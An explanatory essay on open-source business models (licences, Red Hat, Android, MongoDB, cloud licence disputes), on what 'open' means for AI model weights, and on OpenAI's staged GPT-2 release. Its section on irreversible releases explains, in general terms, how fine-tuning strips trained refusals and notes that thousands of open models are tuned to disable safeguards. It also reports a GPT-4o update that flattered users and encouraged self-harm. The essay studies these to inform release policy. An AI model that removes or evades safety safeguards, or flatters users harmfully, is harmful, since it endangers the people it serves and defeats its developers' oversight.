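# Open source as a business strategy and the release of open AI models

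## What "open" means for software and for AI models

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its code. Companies have given such software away for decades and earned money from related things, such as support contracts, hardware or advertising. Some AI companies now do the same with their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Releasing them is a safety decision as well as a commercial one, because the company cannot take them back and anyone who downloads them can alter the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

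"Open" has an older and more settled meaning in software than in AI, where people use it for anything from a downloadable file under a restrictive licence to a project that publishes all its data and code.

### Source code and its licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read and edit. Another program usually translates it into machine code, which computers can run but people find very hard to read or alter. A company that distributes only the machine code keeps practical control of the program. Publishing the source code loosens that control but does not end it, because under copyright law nobody may, by default, copy or adapt the code without its owner's permission. A licence grants that permission and sets its conditions.

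A permissive licence, such as the Apache License 2.0, has few conditions. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing*, someone who improves Apache code may give the result away, sell it or keep it secret. They may also distribute it under a different licence, provided they acknowledge the original. So a company can build a closed product on Apache code.

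A copyleft licence, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, prevents people from turning free software into a proprietary product. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that if authors simply gave up their copyright, a middleman could make a few changes and sell the result as proprietary software, and the buyers would lose the freedom that the authors had meant them to have. Authors who use copyleft therefore keep their copyright and require anyone who redistributes the program, changed or unchanged, to pass on the same freedoms.

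Linksys, a maker of home routers, was accused of breaking this condition in 2003. Andrew Miklas (2003), in *Linksys WRT54G*, reported to the Linux developers' mailing list that one of its wireless routers contained a great deal of GPL software, and that the company had neither credited the authors nor provided the source. After some public pressure, Linksys offered the code for download through a "GPL Code Center". If all that software had been under the Apache licence, Linksys would have had to credit the authors but could have kept its own changes private.

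The GPL's condition applies only to those who redistribute a program, so it does not cover a cloud company that runs a modified copy on its own servers and sells access to it. The GNU Project wrote a variant, the Affero GPL, to cover public services of this kind.

Both families of licence count as open source. *The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences, sets ten criteria. Among other things, the licence must let anyone sell or give away the software and distribute modified versions, and the source code must come in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The licence also may not exclude any person, group or field of activity. A licence that forbids weapons research or shuts out large competitors therefore fails the test, even if its other terms are generous.

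### The parts of a model

An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. People write the programs that train and run it, but its behaviour comes mostly from training.

The architecture specifies which calculations the model performs, in what order, and how many numbers each uses. Someone who has only the architecture can build a model with the same design, but it will produce nonsense until they train it. The weights are the values those numbers have after training. With the architecture, the weights and a modest amount of code, a user can run the model on their own computer, study its internal calculations, copy it and change it. Users usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its own contracts without seeing any of the original training data.

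The training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Someone who has it can check whether it contains a particular novel, the answers to a benchmark or instructions for making a weapon. The training code is the software used to filter this material and train the model. Someone with the code, the data and enough computing power can remove something from the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is not possible with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) concludes that when a developer publishes neither data nor code, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

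### From a closed app to a fully published model

Developers can stop at many points between keeping everything and publishing everything.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Closed app | Type requests and read the answers | Everything, including which model answers |
| Paid interface | Build products that send requests to the model | Weights, filters, logs and accounts |
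| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a private variant on the developer's computers | The same, plus a view of the user's training examples |
| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | Run, copy and change the model within the licence's limits | A legal claim against people who break the licence |
| Downloadable weights, open-source licence | Run, copy and change the model for any purpose | Very little |
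| Full publication | Also inspect the data and retrain from scratch | Very little |

A closed model is one that stays in the top three rows. The largest step is from hosted fine-tuning to downloadable weights, because the model then leaves the developer's computers. Some developers approach this step gradually, a practice called staged release.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed names for the lower half of the table. They would call a model "Weights Available AI" if its licence restricts use, and "Open Weights AI" if the weights and the code for running them carry an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" would also require the training code and, with some exceptions, the training data. "Open Source AI with Open Data" would allow no exceptions. People commonly use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model whose weights the public can download. This looser sense is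 more useful for questions of safety, because a licence clause does not stop a copied file from running.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI in October 2024. The definition is based on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. A developer who wants the label must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can download or buy whatever is obtainable, but the developer does not have to publish the data itself.

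The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this choice mainly on legal grounds. Hospitals cannot hand out patient records. Some countries let a developer train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it, and what is in the public domain in one country may not be in another. If the definition required all the data, open-source AI would be limited to systems trained only on open data, which the Initiative expects to be a tiny niche. It also argues that people who modify a trained model do not usually start from the data. The volunteers who worked on the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important for that purpose. The Initiative's answers are stricter than its definition on one point, because they state that data which anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared", while the definition only requires that such data be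 listed.

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), Bradley Kühn objects that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set. He also criticizes the Initiative for fitting its definition to the few products that existed in 2024, which he says it did because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He is less sure what the rule should be: he regards freely licensed public data as the ideal, but allows that some compromise may be acceptable and thinks the question will take at least a decade to settle. He asked the Initiative to call its text a set of recommendations until then.

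Others went further. Kooyman, presenting the Free Software Foundation's position in 2025, held that training data should be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, wrote the guidelines on which the original software definition was modeled. Debian's *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a proposal, would have treated any model without its original training data as failing those guidelines, but its proposer withdrew it.

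Much of the disagreement is about what "modify" means. The Initiative is right that fine-tuning doesn't require the original training data, and most modification today is fine-tuning. But someone who wants to know why a model has a certain bias, or to build a version that never learned a certain subject, needs that data or something close to it. The G7 ministers' position is closer to that of the critics. As the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges, the ministers' wording lets a developer withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The EU AI Act applies a separate legal test for open licences.

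So far, the best-known releases have fallen short of even the looser rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the Initiative asks for. The sample is small and Mozilla chose it, but RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* found a similar gap in a larger sample of 40 models with downloadable weights. Half had open-source licences, half had restrictive ones, and none came with its full training code.

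Some models do meet the standard. Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute AI2, and Google's T5 all passed the Initiative's own trial, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. RedMonk left Pythia and OLMo out of its survey because they do not compete with the leading models. So for companies with commercially important models, "open" has in practice meant open weights.

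### Why a developer cannot take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault turned up there, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and delete the old file from its page, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on. Ending downloads can still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out.

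Developers who release a model's weights also lose control over most safeguards against misuse. Requests to a closed model go to the developer's computers, where a filter can block them. Staff can also search the logs for patterns of abuse, and the company can close a user's account. A person who runs the weights on their own machine sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no logs to search or account to close. The developer may ship a filter with the weights, but it is a separate program that the user can leave switched off.

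Trained refusals are part of a model's weights. To create them, a developer trains the model on many harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting the weights until refusing becomes the likely response. Fine-tuning works by the same mechanism, so a user can reverse the effect by training the model on examples of compliance. The model usually still has the knowledge it needs to answer, because refusal training mostly teaches it to withhold information and does little to make it forget.

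Removing an open model's safeguards takes little effort. The UK AI Security Institute judged that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the job onerous. They also cite evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and they count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Cleverly worded prompts can get past a closed model's refusals too, but its developer can patch the weakness for every user at once.

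### What "free" weights cost to run

A very large model is expensive to run, even though it may be free to download, because a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The largest open models reach one trillion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs eight of them, which leaves a little room for the calculations. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running eight chips all year costs about $210,000. That pays for one copy of the model, and a service with many users needs more. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the memory needed, but usually reduces quality somewhat.

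Many users therefore pay a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Others choose a smaller model. On one widely used index of model ability, Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip twenty-three points below. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models. This was the most common answer, though security and compliance concerns came within a point of it. Developers who had given up on open models cited cost about as often as those who stayed, but they complained more about operational work, so the price of chips is probably only part of the burden of running a "free" model.

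A developer can make a cheaper model through distillation, which means sending a strong model many questions and training a smaller model to imitate its answers. This does not require the strong model's weights, so a rival can distil a closed model through its paid interface until the owner notices the traffic and closes the account. The owner of an open-weight model cannot see this traffic when a rival runs the model on its own hardware.

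### Two questions about every release

Sales of an open model are rarely all that a company gains by releasing it. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's figures, reports that open models account for 20% of usage, measured by the volume of text processed, but only 4% of revenue. A company that spends heavily on training a model and then publishes it presumably expects a return from somewhere else.

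An open release can enable both useful research and misuse. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with letting independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of its time. The UK AI Security Institute warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with dangerous capabilities. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a particular release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

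## How companies earn money from free software: Red Hat, Android, MongoDB and Redis

Software companies had to make money from free products decades before AI companies did. Most did so by selling a second product that customers want more of when the first is free. Red Hat sells support for a free operating system. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from the search engine and app store that come with it. MongoDB gives away a database and sells extra features and a hosted version. This approach can fail when another company sells the second product, as happened to MongoDB, Redis and others once cloud companies began hosting their code.

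### Complements

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so a company gains if it can push the price of those complements down to what it would be if many sellers offered the same thing. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that this was why large companies were paying developers to write free software. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and consultants find more work when the software they install is cheap. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, so they paid for work on a free desktop environment.

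Suppose a customer will pay $100 for a service that needs two products, A and B, sold by different companies. If A costs $60, the seller of B can charge at most $40, but if A becomes free, that limit rises to $100. The market also grows, because customers who value the service at only $50 had no reason to buy while A cost $60.

The seller of B can keep the extra money only if it faces little competition. If B costs $15 to supply and a second company offers an equally good B, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $15. The customer then keeps most of the gain from a free A.

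Spolsky's examples include companies that got this wrong. IBM published the specifications of its personal computer so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards for it. But Microsoft had kept the right to license the operating system to anyone, and other manufacturers used IBM's documents to clone the whole machine. Computers became a low-margin business, and Microsoft collected a fee on each one. Sun promoted free software to sell hardware, but it also promoted Java, which lets a program run on any manufacturer's hardware, so Sun had little left to sell at a premium.

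*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that a company that owns both products should release A if the extra profit on B exceeds the profit lost on A. Suppose 10,000 customers each value A and B together at $100, and the company sells B to all of them for $40. It also sells its own version of A for $60, but a rival dominates that market and only 1,000 customers buy the company's version. If the company gives A away and everyone switches to it, the company loses $60,000 on A but can raise the price of B to as much as $100, earning up to $600,000 more. If it had started with 9,000 of the customers for A, it would have lost $540,000 on A, and if it had started with all 10,000, the loss would have cancelled out the extra profit on B.

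So companies that are behind are the most tempted to release code. Lerner and Tirole draw this conclusion, and a later model by Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes also finds that firms with weaker products are generally more inclined to open some of their technology. Unlike the simple example, the later model includes a drawback of releasing code, since the released part becomes a free competitor to whatever the firm still sells.

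Some users probably won't switch to a free product. Spolsky points out that it still takes time to install and learn, and that Sun's free office programs had trouble displacing Microsoft's for this reason. However, Lerner and Tirole note in *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (2004) that an open source release may reassure users that nobody can later withdraw the software.

There is also a free-rider problem. If Linux, the free operating system, replaced Windows on personal computers, Intel would sell more chips whether or not it had paid for any of the work. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected corporate subsidies to stay limited unless the companies that benefit formed a consortium. Many of them have since formed one, the Linux Foundation, whose *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* counts roughly 1,500 member companies.

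### Support subscriptions: Red Hat

Red Hat's main product is a tested version of Linux for businesses. The code is under open-source licences, so customers pay for the services and assurances that come with it. Red Hat's annual report for fiscal 2011 (*Form 10-K*) describes a subscription that included agreed levels of support, security updates, bug fixes, upgrades, and compatibility with a list of certified hardware and applications. Customers also got some protection if a third party claimed that the software infringed its rights. A bank could have downloaded similar code for free, but it would have had no vendor to hold responsible if its payment system failed.

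The open code also reduced Red Hat's costs. Developers outside the company wrote and reviewed much of the software, and Red Hat used Fedora, a free version of Linux that it sponsors, to test features that might later go into the paid product.

By 2016 this had made Red Hat the first open-source company with more than $2 billion in annual revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat becomes first $2 billion open-source software vendor* (2016). In fiscal 2019, its last full year as an independent company, Red Hat reported net income of $434 million on revenue of $3.4 billion, 88% of which came from subscriptions. IBM bought the company in July 2019 for about $34 billion, or ten times its annual revenue (IBM, 2019). Red Hat has kept growing under IBM, and its revenue rose 11% in the third quarter of 2026 (IBM, 2026).

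Red Hat managed this even though others could copy its code. From 2004 volunteers published a free near-copy called CentOS, and in 2006 Oracle began selling cheaper support for its own copy. Customers presumably stayed with Red Hat because the copies did not come with access to its engineers or certification from hardware makers. In 2023 Red Hat tightened its terms and stopped publishing the exact source code of its main product to the general public. The GPL allows this because it requires Red Hat to supply source only to those who receive the program.

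Red Hat is the support model's biggest success, so it is a poor basis for judging the model as a whole. Lerner and Tirole discussed it alongside VA Linux, which sold computers built for Linux and was worth $10 billion in December 1999. By 2002, Spolsky was listing VA Linux among the failures. Its computers were a complement to Linux, but they faced plenty of competition because anyone could install Linux on another manufacturer's computer.

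### A free platform for paid services: Android

Google bought the start-up Android in 2005, and the first Android phone went on sale in 2008. Phone makers can use and change the basic system for free, mostly under the Apache licence. Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* lists Android among the releases explained by Spolsky's principle. Cheaper phones put more people online, and Google sells advertising next to their searches.

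Owning a platform also makes Google less dependent on other companies' platforms. Documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google show that it paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

Google doesn't publish separate accounts for Android, so the available figures come from lawsuits. In January 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's code, told a court that Android had generated $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since its launch. In a later case, the figure given for the app store alone was $11.2 billion in revenue in 2019. These figures come from Google's opponents and depend on how much advertising revenue is credited to Android, but even a fraction of that money would justify giving the system away.

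Google kept the most valuable parts of Android closed. The app store, Maps and Gmail are proprietary, and a manufacturer needs Google's agreement to install them. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its conditions. Manufacturers that wanted the app store also had to install Google's search app and browser, and could not sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. An EU court largely upheld the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Amazon's tablets run a modified Android without such an agreement, so Amazon has had to supply its own app store.

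### A free core, paid additions and paid hosting: MongoDB

MongoDB's basic database is free to download. The company charges for Enterprise Advanced, an edition with extra security and management tools for customers who run the database on their own computers. The free edition serves as advertising. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) describes the usual pattern, in which a community grows into a large user base that the company can later turn into paying customers.

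This model makes it hard for the company to decide whether each new feature should go in the free edition. If it includes too much, few people have a reason to upgrade. Holding back too much means fewer people use the product, and someone outside the company may write the missing feature and give it away.

In 2016 MongoDB added Atlas, a hosted version of its database. Customers pay MongoDB to run the database for them, including installation, backups and repairs. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026) reports revenue of $781.7 million for the three months to October 2026, with Atlas revenue up 29% from a year earlier and revenue from Enterprise Advanced and other products up 10%. With total subscription revenue up 24%, these rates imply that Atlas brings in roughly three-quarters of it. The company made an operating profit of $34.1 million in the quarter,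 after a loss of $18.4 million a year earlier.

### Cloud companies and the licence changes

Hosting is a good complement to free code until a larger company offers it too. Amazon already had the data centres, customers and billing system, so it could install a free program and sell access to it by the hour. The original developer still paid for most of the programming (A in the example above), while Amazon, a stronger competitor, sold the hosting (B).

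Copyleft did not prevent cloud companies from keeping all the revenue from hosting free software. MongoDB had used the Affero GPL, which covers public services, but a cloud company could comply by publishing its changes to the database. Elastic and Redis had used permissive licences, which require even less. Between 2018 and 2024, four well-known companies replaced their licences.

| Company and product | Change | Old licence | New licence | Main rival version | What followed |
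|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | Affero GPL | Server Side Public License (SSPL) | Amazon's DocumentDB, a compatible product (January 2019) | MongoDB gave up seeking approval of the SSPL as open source in 2019 |
| Elastic, a search engine | January 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch (April 2021) | Elastic added the Affero GPL as an option in August 2024 |
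| HashiCorp, whose Terraform sets up cloud servers | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License | Business Source License | OpenTofu (September 2023) | IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025 |
| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | BSD, a permissive licence | SSPL or Redis's own licence | Valkey (March 2024) | Redis added the Affero GPL as an option in May 2025 |

The SSPL lets anyone run and modify the software, but a company that sells it as a service must publish the source code of everything it uses to provide that service, including its programs for monitoring, backup and hosting. Amazon could hardly do this without publishing much of its own cloud software. The Elastic License and Redis's own licence are simpler and forbid offering the product as a managed service. HashiCorp's licence forbids commercial use that competes with HashiCorp, and each version reverts to the old open-source licence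 after four years. The Open Source Initiative accepts none of these licences as open source because each restricts a particular kind of business. Some developers of open-weight models have since put revenue clauses in their licences.

A new licence applies only to new versions, so anyone could take the last open version and develop it separately, which is called a fork. Amazon started OpenSearch from the last Apache-licensed release of Elastic's software. A group of smaller companies that depended on Terraform started OpenTofu, which soon moved to the Linux Foundation. Valkey, a fork of Redis, began at the Linux Foundation about a week after Redis changed its terms. Amazon, Google and Oracle supported it, and some of Redis's leading contributors joined. MongoDB is the exception, because Amazon's rival product imitates how programs communicate with MongoDB without using the newly licensed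 code, and a licence can't prevent such imitation.

Elastic and Redis later returned to open source while keeping their other licences. Elastic's founder said that Amazon was by then committed to its own fork, which had cleared up the confusion between the two products. Redis's chief executive said much the same about the cloud companies, but admitted that the move away from open source had hurt the company's relationship with its users and contributors. Both companies had driven Amazon to stop using their code, but this had also given each of them a well-funded free competitor.

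Revenue figures show no clear effect from the licence changes. MongoDB's revenue grew by 61% in the fiscal year in which it changed its licence and by 58% in the next. Elastic's grew by 42% in both. HashiCorp's growth fell from 48% to 23% in the year of its change, although it had started to slow before then. Redis is private and does not publish comparable accounts. None of the three public companies grew faster after changing its licence. They might have lost customers to Amazon otherwise, but these figures can't show that, because we can't observe how the companies would have grown under their old licences. MongoDB's revenue rose from $267 million in fiscal 2019 to about $2 billion in fiscal 2025, but demand for hosted databases was also growing during that time.

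### What the free code is worth

Companies that sell complements capture only part of the value of free code, and the rest goes to its users. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tried to measure the total in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). This is difficult because economists usually measure a product's value by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, but free code has a price of zero and nobody records the quantity.

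*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) describes how researchers estimated the usage and price of open source software. To measure usage, they combined scans of the software inside products at tens of thousands of firms with scans of nearly nine million websites. To estimate price, they counted the lines of code in each widely used package, estimated how many hours it would take to write them from scratch, and multiplied by programmers' wages.

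This produced two estimates. Writing every package once would cost about $4.15 billion, or between $1.2 billion and $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. If every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, or between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion. Firms spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the larger estimate led to the widely repeated claim that they would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source.

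Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that firms would not do this. If a free database vanished, most would buy one from a company that had written it once. An appendix to the study puts the figure for that case at $177 million, about one fifty-thousandth of the headline figure. Whitacre concludes that firms would spend almost nothing extra.

He is right that thousands of firms would not each write their own operating system, and the $8.8 trillion is best read as the cost if nobody shared or sold code. But $177 million looks too low. It is less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of writing the packages once, so sellers would need many years to recover their investment. Sellers with few competitors would also charge well above cost, as the makers of closed software often do. Another weakness of the larger estimate is that much of it seems to depend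 on one programming language. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that packages in Go account for more than $5 trillion of value to users, over four times as much as those in JavaScript, which ranks second.

The smaller estimate, that rewriting all widely used open-source software would cost about $4 billion, is more reliable and more relevant to business strategy. Red Hat alone took in $2.9 billion from subscriptions in a single year, so code is cheap to write compared with what customers will pay for products and services built around it.

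### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Open-source companies gain improvements to their code as well as customers. Someone who finds a fault in Linux can send in a few corrected lines, which the maintainers can read, test and accept without changing the rest. This is possible because the code is divided into small, separate parts, which Lerner and Tirole name as a condition for success. When Netscape released part of its browser's code in 1998, outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the first year, apparently because the parts were too entangled for a newcomer to change one alone.

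A model's weights are even harder to work on. Outsiders can fine-tune a model, and some publish methods that its developer can reuse. But a fine-tuned model is a large set of changed numbers, and the developer can't read them to see what else the fine-tuning changed. The developer can test the new version, but testing is a weaker check than reading a correction to source code.

Large AI models also differ from Linux in who pays for development. Linux began as a few tens of thousands of lines, and thousands of people have extended it since. With a large model, one company usually pays for the training before anyone outside can use the result, and it may have to pay for another long training run to produce a much better model. The free-rider problem is more serious for models because one company bears most of the cost and its competitors get the same file.

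Hosting is also a less reliable source of income for a model developer than it was for MongoDB in 2016. Many providers can host the same open weights within days of a release, and customers can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. Competition between them pushes the price of hosting towards its cost. A company that sells the chips all those providers need is in a better position.

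## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. It released larger versions later, and the full model in November. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, and said it was withholding the larger versions for fear of misuse. Withholding them broke with custom. As Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers share their work, the field expected researchers who published a paper to put their software online promptly so that others could check it and build on it.

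OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. Such a model can write by repeatedly adding a word to an opening sentence. GPT-2 could stay on topic for a page or more, which earlier models rarely managed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that the model produced a reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

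### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or individual weights. The smaller versions wrote less coherent text, which made them less useful to a propagandist. OpenAI published the versions from smallest to largest and used the time between releases to look for harm.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
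| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a template contract for sharing unpublished models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From May, OpenAI also gave selected partners the two largest versions before releasing them to the public. This was an early case of the restricted access that Anthropic later chose for Claude Mythos Preview.

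When OpenAI published the second version, it said it had considered, among other factors, how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how soon other groups would publish something similar, and whether anyone had been caught misusing the version already out. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as good as the 355-million-parameter version. This is an argument from marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term.

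### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make deception cheaper. People already produced fake news, spam and abusive posts, and impersonated others online, but they had to write the text themselves. With a model, they could generate as many variations as they wanted at almost no cost.

OpenAI also wanted to give others time to prepare. It knew some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes the aim as buying time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

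The last reason was that OpenAI thought AI researchers would eventually need their own customs for deciding when to publish dangerous findings, a question biologists and computer security researchers had argued about for years. OpenAI called holding GPT-2 back an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. A rehearsal makes sense even if the model is harmless, because mistakes then do little damage. Evidence that GPT-2 was harmless therefore could not fully settle whether OpenAI had been right to hold it back.

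### Tests of persuasion, detection and misuse

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. In one group of readers, 72% found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a real propagandist might, so the result reflects a human and a model working together. The samples of readers were also small. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) lists 125 people per version of the article in the first round, in July 2019. If the 72% comes from that round, the eleven-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

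Cornell also asked readers to score the credibility of text from three of the four sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. Cornell had surveyed readers of the three models on different dates, so the difference of 0.19 is hard to interpret, but the scores don't suggest that the full model's text was much more credible than that of the 774-million version, which was already public.

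Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million posts from people and 10,000 from a model. A detector that is right about 95% of each would flag 9,500 of the model's posts and 50,000 of the people's, so most of the flagged posts would be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 of the model's posts and 1,000 of the people's. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect.

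Researchers at a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested what extremists could do with GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting versions produced propaganda for each ideology. In November, OpenAI reported that it had so far seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no cases of them using it that way. It added that it could not know of every threat.

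### Copies by students

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two attempts by students became public.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 in the spring of 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. Google had lent him the expensive chips for free through a programme for researchers. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

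Staff at OpenAI talked with Leahy for an hour but did not change his mind about publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, then persuaded him not to. He explained, in a passage quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. He still stood by most of his original case for publishing.

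By that point Leahy had little to publish. His *Addendum* compares his copy with GPT-2 on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, where lower is better. On a test that requires following a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy scored 109. He thought the copy was probably no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. His decision is therefore weak evidence that norms can stop someone from releasing a capable model, though he believed the copy was good when he first promised to listen.

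Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, did publish a copy in late August, when OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version but not the full one. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. It argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best available tools for spotting generated text.

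### The critics and the replies

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking attention. François Chollet, the creator of a popular AI programming library, and others called the announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before the announcement, so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* mocked those headlines but called the advance briefing normal practice.

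In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), Zachary Lipton accepted that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried. He mainly objected that GPT-2 was ordinary research, a step that any of dozens of laboratories might take within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve nothing. He was right that others could do the work, but a comparable model did not become public for six months, partly because some of the laboratories that could have published one chose not to. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a similar model for writing news, and at first kept its large versions private. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator.

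Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, said that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded academics most, and would barely slow down a malicious group with money. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they were not confident the model would do more good than harm, and that OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers. The partnerships that followed helped four research institutions but did little for students and academics elsewhere.

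The most developed exchange was about whether secrecy is the right defence against deception. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from those that deceive. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but a fake photograph loses most of its power to deceive once people know about Photoshop. On this view, OpenAI should have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

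Eric Zelikman, in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), answered that text is different because people rely on it for nearly everything they tell each other. His main worry was faked public support. Someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments on internet rules, which were detectable because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could have written each one differently. Public awareness helps less here than with photographs, because a reader who knows that many comments are fake still cannot tell which ones, or what real people think. Zelikman conceded that the governments and companies with most to gain could train their own models. He still defended withholding the full model, partly because he wanted researchers to practise on a low-stakes case.

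### What the absence of misuse can show

OpenAI's finding of no misuse in November 2019 is compatible with three explanations: nobody had wanted to misuse GPT-2, the delay had kept the model from people who did, or a moderate amount of misuse had gone unnoticed because detectors were unreliable.

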